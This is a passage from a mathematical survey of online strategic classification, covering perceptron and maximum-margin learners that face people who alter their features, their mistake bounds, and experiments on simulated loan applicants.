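4. It then adds a small amount to the weight of one of the most attractive features, which breaks any tie.

The last two steps never reduce v·w, because they only increase weights, and v has no negative ones. Each mistake therefore still adds at least γ to v·w. Their bound is

((d + 1)(R + α)² + 1)/γ²,

where d is the number of features and α is the largest α_i. With R = 1, γ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and ten features, that is 2,575 mistakes.

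The factor d + 1 makes the bound depend on the dimension, which margin bounds usually avoid. The factor appears because the proof treats each weight that the learner resets to zero as a possible addition to the length of w. But replacing a negative weight with zero makes w shorter, so the factor can be dropped, which gives a bound of ((R + α)² + 1)/γ², or 325 in the example. The 1 comes from breaking ties and shrinks if the learner adds less to break them. Unlike with Euclidean costs, the bound still depends on α, because lowering one feature can make an input longer.

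Shen and colleagues' version also resets negative weights to zero, and it covers costs measured in any p-norm. For a separator through the origin, their theorem gives the same bound of 325 mistakes if γ is the Euclidean margin. Their stated bound includes a factor of up to d because they measure the margin in a norm that matches the costs.

They also identify the general condition behind all these proofs. A surrogate keeps its margin under v if the direction in which people move has a non-negative dot product with v. With Euclidean costs, that direction is w, and the updates keep v·w from becoming negative. With other costs, the dot product has to be kept non-negative in another way, such as by the assumption about signs. Without such an assumption, Shen and colleagues prove a finite bound for their perceptron only if the margin, measured in the norm of the costs, exceeds α. That bound has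 (γ − α)² in the denominator, like the one for an arbitrary adversary. For every non-Euclidean norm, they construct randomly drawn data with a margin of at most α on which the perceptron without the reset makes infinitely many mistakes with probability at least one third. Their maximum-margin learner doesn't need the assumption about signs to have a finite bound for any positive margin, for a broad class of norms that doesn't include ℓ1.

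### When the learner doesn't know the reach

So far the learner has used the true α to set both its threshold and its surrogate points. With Euclidean costs, the effect of using an estimate α′ instead depends on whether α′ is too large or too small.

If the estimate α′ is too high, some people whose true score is positive can't reach the acceptance boundary. They stay strictly between the hyperplane and that boundary, where nobody would appear if α′ were right, so a single person in this region proves that α′ is too high. Until one appears, the usual mistake bound applies with α′ in place of α.

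If α′ is too low, some people with slightly negative true scores can reach the boundary, and the learner doesn't pull them back far enough. The surrogate's margin shrinks by at most α − α′. If the estimate is low by at most γ/2, at least half the margin remains, and Ahmadi and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by

4(R + α′ + γ/2)²/γ².

If the learner exceeds this number without seeing anyone in the empty region, α′ must be too low by more than γ/2.

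Every wrong estimate that leads to too many mistakes thus reveals the direction of its error, so the learner can search for α by repeated halving. There are about 2R/γ candidates at intervals of γ/2, and the search needs about log₂(2R/γ) of them. For each one, the learner starts again from w = 0. The total number of mistakes is at most of order

(R²/γ²)·log(R/γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, five estimates are enough. The surrogates again have length at most R, so the learner can abandon an estimate after 401 mistakes, which gives a total of about 2,000 mistakes. The search has to store both the lowest estimate that was too high and the highest that was too low. Ahmadi and colleagues' pseudocode stores only the highest that was too low, so it may return to estimates it has already ruled out.

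The learner doesn't need to know γ either. It can start with the guess γ = 2R and halve the guess whenever it makes more mistakes than the bound for that guess allows. Each halving raises the bound more than fourfold, so the last few guesses account for most of the total, which is of the same order as the bound for a known γ.

This method doesn't extend in general to the case where each feature has its own cost to alter. If its estimates of these costs are wrong, the learner can't identify which feature people have altered, so it has no way to choose the direction of its correction. Ahmadi and colleagues solve only the case in which people can alter one known feature, and leave the rest as an open problem.

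### People with different reaches

People may also differ in how far they will go. Suppose that every reach lies between α_min and α_min + γ/2. The learner can use α_min for everyone, since this is at most γ/2 too low for anyone, and the previous argument gives at most

4(R + α_min + γ/2)²/γ²

mistakes. The corollary that states this result, in the 2021 paper and in its 2020 preprint, lacks the square on the bracket, although the proposition from which it follows has it. The omission must be a slip, because the printed formula depends on the units. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α_min = 0.5, it allows 620 mistakes where the correct formula allows 961. If those lengths are in metres, the same data in centimetres would allow only six, but an adversary can force 100.

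The argument also works for other spreads. If the longest and shortest reach differ by s, a surrogate loses at most s of its margin, and its length is still at most R. The learner therefore makes at most

R²/(γ − s)²

mistakes, provided that s is less than γ. For s = γ/2 and the numbers above, that is 400. Uncertainty about the reach thus has much the same effect as an adversary's perturbation size ε, while the part of the reach that everyone shares costs nothing.

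This learner can permanently reject honest people who should be accepted. Someone who never alters their features has, in effect, a reach of zero. Suppose everyone else has a reach of 0.5 and the learner sets its threshold accordingly. An honest positive person at (0.3, 0) is at most 0.3 from any hyperplane through the origin, so the learner rejects them every time, however often it updates.

If the spread is 2γ or more, no learner has a guarantee. Suppose an honest positive person stands at (γ, 0) and a negative person with a reach of 2γ stands at (−γ, 0). Any rule that accepts the point (γ, 0) also accepts the negative person, who can move there, and any rule that rejects it misclassifies the honest person. Whatever rule a deterministic learner publishes, the adversary can send a person whom the rule misclassifies.

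### Boundaries that miss the origin

With strategic agents and Euclidean costs, learning the offset as the weight of a constant extra feature undermines the proof. Agents can't alter the constant feature, so they no longer move in the direction of the full weight vector. The proof requires v·w to be non-negative for the features they can alter, but in the enlarged space it shows only that v·w plus the product of the two offsets is non-negative.

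In the earlier one-feature example, the rule 2x − 3 separates the value 1, labelled −1, from the value 2, labelled +1. If a person with the value 1 arrives first, the mistake sets the learner's weight and offset both to −1. Their dot product with (2, −3) is 1, as the proof requires. But the learner now gives small values of x higher scores, so people who want to be accepted will lower x, even though the separating rule accepts high values. To undo such a move, the learner raises x again, which moves a negative person's surrogate towards the positive side, so the proof no longer guarantees the surrogate's margin.

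Ahmadi and colleagues move the origin to a point near the true boundary:

1. Accept everyone until the first mistake, which reveals a negative person's true features x⁻.
2. Reject everyone until the next mistake, which reveals a positive person's true features x⁺.
3. The segment from x⁻ to x⁺ must cross the true boundary. Pick points along it at intervals of γ/2.
4. Treat the first of these points as the origin and run the strategic perceptron. If it makes too many mistakes, start again from the next point.

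At least one of the candidates is within γ/2 of the place where the segment crosses the boundary. With that candidate as the origin, a rule through it separates the true features with a margin of at least γ/2, and no input is longer than 2R. The strategic perceptron then makes at most 4(2R + α)²/γ² mistakes. The segment is at most 2R long, so there are at most about 4R/γ candidates, and the total is at most

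16R(2R + α)²/γ³.

Since α is at most R in this model, the bound is of order R³/γ³. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the bound is 100,000 mistakes. The learner also needs γ, or a positive lower limit on it, as an input to space the candidates and determine when to discard one.

With feature-by-feature costs, the constant feature causes no such trouble. People move only in the directions of individual features, and the assumption about signs already ensures that none of these directions conflicts with v. Altering the constant feature has an infinite cost, so nobody does it. The bound changes only because the inputs and the comparator become longer. If the comparator's scale makes its nearest example have a score of 1, and b is the size of its offset on that scale, Ahmadi and colleagues give

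(1 + (d + 1)(R + α + 1)²)·(1/γ + b)².

They left open whether the cubic bound for Euclidean costs can be reduced to order R²/γ². Shen and colleagues later found learners that handle an offset without searching for a new origin.

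## Can a learner leave people no reason to manipulate?

A learner can classify everyone correctly and still give some people a reason to alter their features every time they apply. The strategic perceptron may settle on such a rule, because it stops updating once it stops making mistakes. Shen and colleagues asked whether a learner can keep both mistakes and manipulations low. Their main learner recomputes a maximum-margin classifier from the surrogate points after every round. It makes finitely many mistakes whenever the margin γ is positive, even if the best boundary does not pass through the origin. If γ is also greater than the manipulation reach α, people alter their features only finitely many times.

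From here on, γ is the widest margin that any rule with an offset achieves on people's true features.

### Correct decisions that still reward manipulation

Shen and colleagues give an example with six people and α = 0.5. The learner raises its threshold as before, so it accepts only people who show features at least 0.5 beyond its hyperplane. The table gives each person's true signed distance from the hyperplane for two rules whose hyperplanes pass through the origin.

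| Person | True label | Distance under (0, 1) | Distance under (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| (2, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1.79 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |

Both rules judge all six people correctly. Moving 0.5 would use up the full value of being accepted. Under (0, 1), the positive people are already past the acceptance boundary and the negative people would have to move 1.5 to reach it, so everyone shows their true features. Under (1, 2), the person at (−1, 1) is 0.05 short of the boundary and moves to about (−0.98, 1.05), which uses up about a tenth of the value of acceptance at every application.

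The number of mistakes does not show how often people manipulate their features. With the raised threshold, a negative person who moves always causes a mistake, because people move only if the move gets them accepted. A positive person who moves is correctly accepted, so the learner can make no mistakes even when many positive people move. These moves burden the people who make them and hide true features that the learner could use.

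Positive people move exactly when their true distance from the hyperplane is at least 0 but less than α. The maximum-margin classifier puts every positive person at a distance of γ or more, so nobody has a reason to move if γ is at least α.

### Solving the maximum-margin problem on surrogate points

The learner can't compute that classifier directly, because it may never see the true features. The strategic maximum-margin algorithm uses surrogate points instead:

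1. Accept everyone at first. If the first person turns out to be negative, reject everyone until a positive person arrives. If the first person is positive, keep accepting everyone until a negative person arrives. Store the features of everyone who arrives during this phase.
2. Compute the maximum-margin classifier, with an offset, for all the stored points. Scale its weight vector w to length 1, and let b be its offset and m its margin.
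3. Accept the next person if w·x′ + b ≥ α.
4. When the true label arrives, store the person's surrogate point under that label and return to step 2.

The first step costs at most two mistakes. Nobody alters anything during it, because the decision doesn't depend on the features.

This learner computes surrogate points using the strategic perceptron's rule, but it stores a surrogate for everyone, including people it classified correctly. If a positive person moved, their surrogate can be up to α farther out than their true features.

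Suppose that (1, −1) and (2, 1) arrive first. The learner wrongly accepts the first and wrongly rejects the second. The maximum-margin classifier for these two points has direction (1, 2), and its offset puts (−1, 1) at a signed distance of −0.22 from the boundary. If that person comes next, they can't move far enough to be accepted, and the learner makes its third mistake. With the new point included, the maximum-margin classifier has direction (0, 1) and no offset. From then on, the learner judges all six people correctly and nobody moves.

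### Why the surrogates stay separable

The method would fail if the surrogate points became inseparable, which can happen even when the true features are separable. Let v be the unit weight vector of the true maximum-margin classifier and b* its offset. As in the strategic perceptron's proof, a surrogate keeps the full margin γ under v if v·w ≥ 0 for the rule w in force at the time. This also holds for a positive person who moved, whose surrogate lies farther out in the direction of w.

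For the strategic perceptron, an offset could make v·w negative. The maximum-margin classifier prevents this. Let p and q be the closest points of the two convex hulls, p on the positive side and q on the negative side. The vector w points straight from q to p, and the distance between them is 2m, so p − q = 2m·w. If v separates the stored points with margin γ, it also separates their hulls with that margin:

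v·p + b* ≥ γ  and  v·q + b* ≤ −γ.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the offset and gives v·(p − q) ≥ 2γ, so

v·w ≥ γ/m.

The rest follows by induction. The first stored points are true features, so v separates them with margin γ and the first rule has a positive v·w. The next surrogate then keeps its margin under v, so the next rule also has a positive v·w, and the same argument applies at each later step. Since v always separates the stored points with margin γ, the current margin m never falls below γ.

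The inequality also limits how far the learner can be from its target. The cosine of the angle between w and v is at least γ/m, so when m is within 10 percent of γ, the angle is at most 25 degrees.

### Each mistake shrinks the margin

The learner makes a mistake exactly when the person's surrogate is on the wrong side of the unraised hyperplane w·x + b = 0, or on it. Suppose this happens with a positive person whose surrogate is s. The point p is at distance m on the positive side, so the segment from p to s covers a distance of at least m towards the hyperplane. Let D be the greatest distance between any two surrogates. That segment is at most D long, so the cosine of the angle between it and the direction from p to q is at least m/D.

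The new positive hull contains this whole segment, and some point on it is closer to q than p was. The line through p and s passes within 2m√(1 − m²/D²) of q. If the closest point of the line lies beyond s, then s itself is close enough to q to give at least the same reduction. The new margin therefore satisfies

m_new² ≤ m²(1 − m²/D²).

A mistake on a negative person has the same effect. Since m is at least γ, each mistake multiplies m² by at most 1 − γ²/D². The margin starts at D/2 or less and never falls below γ, so the number of mistakes after the start is at most

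(2D²/γ²)·ln(D/(2γ)).

Shen and colleagues' bound has this order, (D²/γ²)·log(D/γ). The logarithm is in fact unnecessary, because a mistake shrinks m by a larger factor when m is large. Taking reciprocals of the inequality for m_new² gives

1/m_new² ≥ 1/m² + 1/D².

Each mistake thus adds at least 1/D² to a quantity that never exceeds 1/γ², so there are at most D²/γ² mistakes after the start.

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, D is at most 2R + 2α = 3. The bound with the logarithm is then about 4,900 mistakes, and the bound without it is 900, plus two mistakes at the start. For the same numbers, Ahmadi and colleagues' search for a new origin has a bound of 100,000 mistakes. It also requires γ in advance, while the maximum-margin learner requires only α.

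The bound can be even smaller when each class is compact. In the argument, p and s belong to the same class and are at least m apart. If the surrogates within each class are always less than γ apart, the learner can't make any mistakes after the start.

Shen and colleagues also prove a finite bound for other costs if the norm and its dual are strictly convex, meaning their unit balls have no flat sides. This covers the p-norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity. Each mistake again shrinks the margin by a fixed factor, but they give an explicit formula for that factor only in the Euclidean case.

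### When people stop altering their features

Moves by negative people cause mistakes, so the mistake bound already limits the number of these moves. When a positive person moves, their surrogate lies on the acceptance boundary, at distance α from the hyperplane. If γ > α, then m > α too, and the surrogate falls inside the empty strip between the classes. This shrinks the margin, but by less than a mistake would, because the surrogate is only m − α closer to the hyperplane than p is.

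Let M be the number of mistakes after the start and P the number of times that a positive person moves. The reciprocal argument then gives

M + (1 − α/γ)²·P ≤ D²/γ².

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, D is at most 2.1 and the right-hand side is 441. Each move by a positive person counts as a quarter of a mistake, so there are at most 1,764 such moves. This limit grows without bound as α approaches γ. Shen and colleagues prove a similar trade-off with a logarithmic factor.

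These limits hold for every sequence of people, including one that an adversary chooses. Convergence to the true maximum-margin classifier requires further assumptions, because the people who determine it might never arrive. Shen and colleagues assume that the true features are independent draws from one distribution, and that a draw has a positive chance of landing within any given distance of any possible feature vector. If γ is also greater than α, the learner's rule converges to this classifier with probability 1. After the last manipulation, all new surrogates are true features, and they eventually come arbitrarily close to the points that determine v. The old surrogates don't prevent convergence, because v also separates them with margin γ. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

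### A reach greater than the margin

If α is greater than γ, the maximum-margin classifier with its threshold raised by α no longer keeps everyone truthful. The positive person nearest the original boundary is only γ away from it, so they fall below the raised threshold and have to move to be accepted.

The learner may also settle on a rule other than the maximum-margin one. In Shen and colleagues' example, there are positive people at (0, 1) and (−2, 1), a negative person at (−2, −1), and α = √2. The true maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), with γ = 1. If each arrival is equally likely to be any of the three, (−2, 1) has a one in three chance of appearing last. In that case, the learner starts from the other two, which give it the direction (1, 1) and a margin of √2. The person at (−2, 1) then arrives on the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and moves to (−1, 2), at distance √2 from it. This surrogate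 already meets the current margin, so the rule stays the same. The learner makes no more mistakes, but this person moves at every application, which uses up the whole benefit of acceptance.

Shen and colleagues also remark that when γ is less than α, every rule either misclassifies someone or makes someone move. This is too strong, because in their own example the rule "accept if the second feature is at least 0.7" does neither. Both positive people already qualify, and the negative person would have to move 1.7, which is farther than √2.

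A linear rule can judge everyone correctly and keep everyone truthful exactly when γ is greater than α/2. If it is, the learner can raise the threshold of the maximum-margin classifier by α/2 instead of α. The positive people are all past the acceptance boundary, and the negative people are at least γ + α/2 away from it, which is more than α. Conversely, if such a rule exists, every positive person is on or beyond its acceptance boundary and every negative person is more than α short of it. The classes are therefore more than α apart, measured perpendicular to the boundary, so γ is more than α/2.

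The same change works during learning. Suppose that the algorithm raises every threshold by α/2 but still pulls negative people on the acceptance boundary back by the full α. The surrogates stay separable for the same reason as before. After any mistake or manipulation, the surrogate is at most α/2 from the hyperplane on the correct side, or else on the wrong side, so it shrinks the margin if γ is greater than α/2. At most

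D²/(γ − α/2)²

rounds after the start then involve a mistake or a manipulation. In the example with three people, the person at (−2, 1) moves twice and then never again. The drawback is that this version can keep making mistakes if γ is α/2 or less, since negative people may then reach the boundary even under the best rule. Raising the threshold by the full α guarantees finitely many mistakes for every positive γ.

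### One gradient step per round

The maximum-margin problem grows by one point per round. For Euclidean costs, Shen and colleagues offer a cheaper version that takes a single step towards the solution in each round instead of solving the problem. It has the same start and the same surrogates, and also keeps a working direction z, which begins as the first maximum-margin direction. In round t, it does the following:

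1. Find the stored positive point with the lowest score under z and the stored negative point with the highest.
2. Add their difference, positive minus negative, to z with a step size of 1/√t. If z is then longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.
3. Use as the new weight vector w the average of all the working directions so far, weighted by their step sizes.
4. Choose the offset so that the hyperplane lies midway between the nearest positive and negative points.

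The offset cancels again, so each difference has a dot product of at least 2γ with v. The steps therefore keep z, and hence w, from pointing away from v, and the surrogates remain separable.

This version also makes finitely many mistakes for every positive γ. If γ is greater than α, it causes finitely many manipulations, and under the same assumptions about the draws it converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Shen and colleagues don't give an explicit limit on either count. The learner still has to store every surrogate and search them all in each round.

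### The projected strategic perceptron

Shen and colleagues' third learner needs even less memory, because it stores only its weights and offset. After a mistake, it adds yx̃ to w and y to b. It then projects the result onto a set of permitted rules, moving to the nearest rule in the set. The set can contain all linear rules, only those through the origin, or only those without negative weights. When the rules pass through the origin and costs are Euclidean, this learner is Ahmadi and colleagues' strategic perceptron.

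The permitted set matters because the perceptron has no hulls to keep w aligned with v. If it allows all rules, the best rule has unit weights and offset b*, and costs are Euclidean, the mistake bound is

(1 + b*²)((R + α)² + 1)/(γ − α)².

With R = 1, γ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and b* = 0.5, the bound is 1,051 mistakes. If the best rule has no negative weights and the learner enforces this, γ² replaces (γ − α)² and the bound falls to 262. The next table compares the conditions for all three learners.

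| Learner | Costs | Finitely many mistakes if | Finitely many manipulations if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin | strictly convex norm and dual | γ > 0 | γ > α |
| Gradient version | Euclidean | γ > 0 | γ > α |
| Perceptron, all rules | any norm | γ > α | no guarantee |
| Perceptron, rules through the origin | Euclidean | γ > 0 and the best rule passes through the origin | no guarantee |
| Perceptron, no negative weights | any p-norm | γ > 0 and the best rule has no negative weights | no guarantee |

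The six people from the first example show why the last three rows have no guarantee against manipulation. Here γ = 1 is twice α, so there is a rule that keeps everyone truthful. Suppose (1, −1) arrives first and (2, 1) second. The perceptron that allows all rules makes a mistake on each and reaches the weights (1, 2) with an offset of zero. It now classifies everyone correctly, so it never changes again, and the person at (−1, 1) moves every time. The perceptron restricted to rules through the origin ends up with the same rule.

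The version without negative weights does worse, although it finds the perfect direction after one mistake. After the mistake on (1, −1), the update gives the weights (−1, 1) and the offset −1, and the projection changes the weights to (0, 1). All four positive people are then exactly on the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Each moves the full 0.5 to be accepted, which uses up the whole benefit of acceptance. The learner makes no further mistakes, so it never corrects its offset.

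### Simulated applicants for real loans

Shen and colleagues compared the three learners on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform. Each application had six features, such as the length of the applicant's credit history. Each label recorded the loan's status, and about 42 percent of the labels were positive.

Real applications are not linearly separable, so the researchers first fitted a support vector classifier, then removed every application that it misclassified or that lay within a distance ρ of its boundary. With ρ set to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04, this removed between 18 and 23 percent of the applications and left a margin of at least ρ. The researchers simulated manipulation by calculating how each applicant would respond to the current rule under Euclidean costs, with α equal to 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times ρ. They used the version of the perceptron that allows all rules.

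Across 15,000 applicants, the maximum-margin learner made nine mistakes in every setting, all among the first 250 applicants. The gradient version made between 128 and 319, and the perceptron between 625 and 1,017. Both were still making mistakes at the end. The reach had little effect on the number of mistakes.

The researchers ran a second experiment on artificial data with six features, drawn from a normal distribution and restricted to a ball. They labelled each point by the sign of the sum of its features, removed points near the boundary, and shifted the rest so that the best boundary passed through the origin. They built this fact into the perceptron alone, by restricting it to rules through the origin. The maximum-margin learner still made the fewest mistakes, three or four, while the gradient version made 17 to 38 and the perceptron made 28 to 104.

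The next table shows how many of the 15,000 people altered their features in each experiment.

| ρ | Reach α | Loans: maximum-margin | Loans: gradient | Loans: perceptron | Artificial: maximum-margin | Artificial: gradient | Artificial: perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8ρ | 2 | 70 | 83 | 6 | 44 | 74 |
| 0.02 | 0.8ρ | 4 | 63 | 155 | 4 | 28 | 68 |
| 0.04 | 0.8ρ | 4 | 175 | 241 | 5 | 18 | 173 |
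| 0.01 | 1.2ρ | 45 | 121 | 131 | 106 | 164 | 162 |
| 0.02 | 1.2ρ | 97 | 94 | 209 | 291 | 259 | 214 |
| 0.04 | 1.2ρ | 197 | 304 | 355 | 547 | 425 | 534 |

When the reach was below ρ, and therefore below the margin, almost nobody manipulated the maximum-margin learner. When the reach was 1.2ρ, that learner lost much of its advantage, and on the artificial data with ρ = 0.02 or 0.04 it caused more manipulations than either of the other two learners. Shen and colleagues write that it caused the fewest in all cases, but their figures contradict this at 1.2ρ. The results fit the theory, which guarantees a limit on manipulations only if γ is greater than α.

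An early manipulation can also delay convergence, as happened with the loan data. With ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.04, an applicant who helped determine the best boundary arrived while the rule was still poor and altered their features. The learner stored only the altered features, and nobody similar came later, so its rule stayed about 0.001 away from the best one. A second pass through the data with ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.8ρ brought the rule much closer.

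The maximum-margin learner took about 25 seconds to process the 15,000 loan applicants, compared with 5.6 seconds for the gradient version and half a second for the perceptron. It skipped solving the maximum-margin problem whenever a new surrogate already met the current margin. Without that shortcut, it could take up to 2,000 seconds.

### When the learner sees features imprecisely

When a learner recomputes an exact separator, a single inconsistent point can leave no separator to find. Shen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the features that the loan applicants showed. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per feature and ρ = 0.01, the surrogates became inseparable. The maximum-margin problem, in the form they solve, then has only the zero rule as its solution, so the learner accepts everyone. It made more than 7,200 mistakes in 15,000 rounds. The gradient version made about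 470 mistakes, up from about 310 without noise, while the perceptron made about 1,000 with or without noise.

With the same noise but ρ = 0.02 or 0.04, the maximum-margin learner still made the fewest mistakes, between 39 and 205. Shen and colleagues have no theory for noisy features. They suggest that the gradient version may do better because it can keep updating when the surrogates are inseparable, whereas the maximum-margin learner stays at the zero rule.

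Lenders also rarely learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid. *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) studies a learner that sees labels only for the people it accepts, and some of those labels are wrong. The learner's rule converges to the best one. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best rule, grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds.

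## What if labels are noisy, or the possible changes are not a matter of distance?

A single wrong label can make the strategic perceptron err forever, even if one linear rule classifies everyone else correctly. A learner can avoid this by accepting everyone in occasional random rounds, or by restarting after too many mistakes. If people's true features follow a suitable distribution, the learner can also tolerate a small share of wrong labels and needs few labels in total. When people choose from a list of permitted changes, the number of unavoidable mistakes depends on the structure of that list, not on a margin.

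### One wrong label, endless mistakes

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with a reach of α = 5. One person arrives once, and then four others arrive in turn, over and over.

| Person | True label | Decision | Point that the learner uses | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | −1 | accept | (4, 3) | (−4, −3) |
| (−1, −7) | −1 | accept | (3, −4) | (−7, 1) |
| (3, 2) | +1 | reject | (3, 2) | (−4, 3) |
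| (−1, 7) | −1 | accept | (3, 4) | (−7, −1) |
| (3, −2) | +1 | reject | (3, −2) | (−4, −3) |

After the fifth person, the weights are back where they were after the first, so every later decision is wrong too. The rule (1, 0), with its threshold raised by 5, misclassifies only the first person. The two positive people move by 2 and pass, while the other two negative people would have to move by 6 to pass.

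Nobody in this example changes their features. The people at (−1, −7) and (−1, 7) are already on the acceptance boundary, but the learner can't distinguish them from people who moved there, so it shifts them back by the full reach. This is normally harmless, but the update on the first person has turned w away from the good rule v = (1, 0), with v·w = −4. Shifting people back against w now moves them towards v's positive side, raising their first feature from −1 to 3. In the points that the learner uses from then on, both classes have the same average, (3, 0), so no line separates them. An ordinary perceptron that used the true features would make 12 mistakes and then no more.

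The usual hinge-loss bound still holds for the surrogate points, but it is useless here because the loss on those points keeps growing. With a target margin of 1, the rule (1, 0) has a total hinge loss of 5 on the true features, all from the first person. On the surrogates, it loses another 4 each time one of the other negative people arrives. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore left open whether a learner can have a mistake bound in terms of the hinge loss on true features.

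### Bounds in terms of true features

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, answer this question with a randomised learner:

1. Divide the T rounds into K blocks of equal length.
2. In one random round of each block, accept everyone. Nobody has a reason to move, so the learner sees true features.
3. Run an ordinary perceptron on these K people only.
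4. In all other rounds, use the perceptron's current weights with the threshold raised by α.

The random rounds cost at most K mistakes. In the other rounds, the raised threshold gives the same decisions as w would give on true features, so the person sampled from a block is a fair test of that block's rule. The perceptron makes at most R²/ρ² + 2L′ mistakes on the sample, where ρ is the target margin and L′ is the comparator's hinge loss on the sample. Scaling this up by the block length T/K gives an expected total of at most K + (T/K)·R²/ρ² + 2L, where L is the comparator's hinge loss over all rounds. Choosing K = √T·R/ρ gives

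2L + 2√T·R/ρ.

In the example above, this bound allows 1,424 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 14,152 in a million. The error rate falls towards zero, but the number of mistakes has no fixed limit. The proof assumes that the sequence doesn't depend on the learner's random choices, though Ahmadi, Blum and Yang remark that a similar bound holds without this assumption.

A limit that doesn't grow with T is possible too, if the loss may be multiplied instead of added. Suppose the strategic perceptron starts again from w = 0 whenever it has made more than 4R²/ρ² mistakes. If everyone in a run had a margin of at least ρ/2 under the comparator, the run would stay within that limit. Every abandoned run therefore includes somebody who falls short of ρ/2. Each such person has a hinge loss above one half, so there are at most 2L of them, and the total is at most

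(2L + 1)(4R²/ρ² + 1).

In the example, only the first person has a margin below 1, so the learner can use the full margin and restart after its 51st mistake. It then makes two more mistakes and classifies everyone correctly after that. However, the user has to choose ρ in advance, while the ordinary perceptron's bound holds for every ρ at once. It still appears to be an open question whether a strategic learner can match the ordinary bound, which adds the loss to R²/ρ² and has no √T term.

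Ahmadi and colleagues also left open two other problems. Shen and colleagues have settled the one about the offset with a maximum-margin learner, which improves the cubic bound to order R²/γ².

The other problem arises when people can alter each feature at its own unknown cost. A finite mistake bound still exists. Under the best rule, positive people can reach scores at least 2γ higher than negative people can, so the rule still classifies everyone correctly after a slight change to its direction or threshold. A fine enough grid of linear rules therefore contains a perfect one, whatever the costs, and a learner can try the rules one by one, dropping each after its first mistake. This bounds the number of mistakes by the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of features. A practical bound still seems to be missing. In December 2025, *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic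 Perceptron* only conjectured that its method extends to unknown costs and to feature-by-feature costs.

### Learning only from people it rejects

That paper handles wrong labels without surrogate points. It also assumes that labels are expensive, as when a human expert has to review each application, so the learner must choose whose label to request.

The method relies on the fact that people whom the learner rejects show their true features. With the threshold raised by the reach α, they are exactly the people whose true score is negative. The learner keeps a weight vector w of length 1 and scales each person's features to length 1, which gives x̂. It requests a label only if it has rejected the person and w·x̂ lies between −b and −b/2, a narrow band just below the hyperplane. If the label turns out to be positive, it replaces w by

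w − 2(w·x̂)x̂.

This reverses the sign of the person's score and keeps the length of w at 1. For example, if w = (1, 0) and x̂ is about (−0.1, 0.995), the new w is about (0.98, 0.2) and the score rises from −0.1 to 0.1. (The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would turn w the wrong way and make it longer.)

An update on a correct label never increases the angle between w and the best rule u. Every update moves w by at most 2b, which limits the damage from a wrong label. The ordinary perceptron lacks this protection when a mislabeled point is far from its boundary. The learner works in stages, and each stage halves the upper bound on the angle to u and roughly halves the width of the band.

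The guarantee assumes that true features are independent, uniform draws from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and that u passes through the origin. At most a fraction ν of labels may disagree with u. For a chosen accuracy ε, the learner ends with a rule that, with high probability, disagrees with u on at most a fraction ε of people. Up to further logarithmic factors:

- It requests d·log(1/ε) labels.
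- It sees d/ε people.
- It makes d·log(1/ε) more mistakes than u would.

Going from 1 percent to 0.01 percent roughly doubles the number of labels needed but requires about a hundred times as many people. The noise rate ν must also be smaller than ε by a logarithmic factor, so the learner is not guaranteed to get much closer to u than ν.

An adversary could defeat this learner by sending only negative people whom the current rule accepts, because the learner would never update. Under the uniform distribution, ignoring accepted people loses nothing, because every point x is as likely as its mirror image −x, and a positive person at x gives the same information about u as a negative person at −x. The distribution also ensures that enough people land in the band, and it makes the chance that two rules disagree proportional to the angle between them. The new bounds require no margin, but they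 grow with the dimension. R²/γ² would give no limit here, because uniform draws come arbitrarily close to u's boundary. If the density in different directions varies by a constant factor, the guarantees weaken only by constant factors.

### Permitted changes as a graph

Many real changes aren't movements over a distance. For example, a loan applicant can close a credit card but can't add ten years to a credit history. A manipulation graph represents such options with a vertex for each possible feature vector and an arrow from x to x′ if a person whose true features are x can present x′. As before, people who would be rejected move to an accepted vertex if an arrow leads to one, and otherwise stay where they are. A distance model is the special case in which arrows lead from x to every point within α. The learner now has a list of N candidate rules of any kind instead of linear rules with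 a margin, and one of the N would classify everyone correctly after they responded to it.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that majority voting can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Their example is a star, with a central vertex joined in both directions to Δ leaves, and one candidate rule per leaf that accepts only that leaf. A positive person arrives at the centre in every round. Each candidate would judge this person correctly, because the person would move to the leaf it accepts. But if Δ is at least 3, no vertex is accepted by a majority of the candidates, so the vote rejects everyone, is wrong in every round and never rules out a candidate.

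Their remedy is to accept a vertex when at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it, where Δ is the greatest number of changes open to anyone. If the learner wrongly accepts a person seen at v, it drops every rule that accepts v. If it wrongly rejects a person, that person hasn't moved, and the learner drops every rule that rejects all the vertices within their reach. Either way, at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules drop out and the correct one stays, so there are at most

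(Δ + 2)·ln N

mistakes. On the star, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make Δ − 1. If the published rule accepts the centre, the adversary sends a negative person from some leaf, who moves to the centre. If it accepts a leaf but not the centre, the adversary sends a negative person from that leaf. If it accepts nothing, the adversary sends a positive person at the centre. Each round eliminates at most one candidate.

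Without manipulation, the learner would make at most one mistake on the star by rejecting everyone until a positive person reveals the right leaf. Manipulation causes more mistakes here than with Euclidean moves because the learner can't safely infer where a person started. A negative person seen at the centre could have come from almost any leaf.

Wrong labels also lead to more mistakes in this setting. If the best candidate would make OPT mistakes, a weighted version of the vote makes at most e(Δ + 2)(ln N + OPT) mistakes, where e is about 2.72. The star example shows that a deterministic learner cannot in general avoid the factor Δ on OPT.

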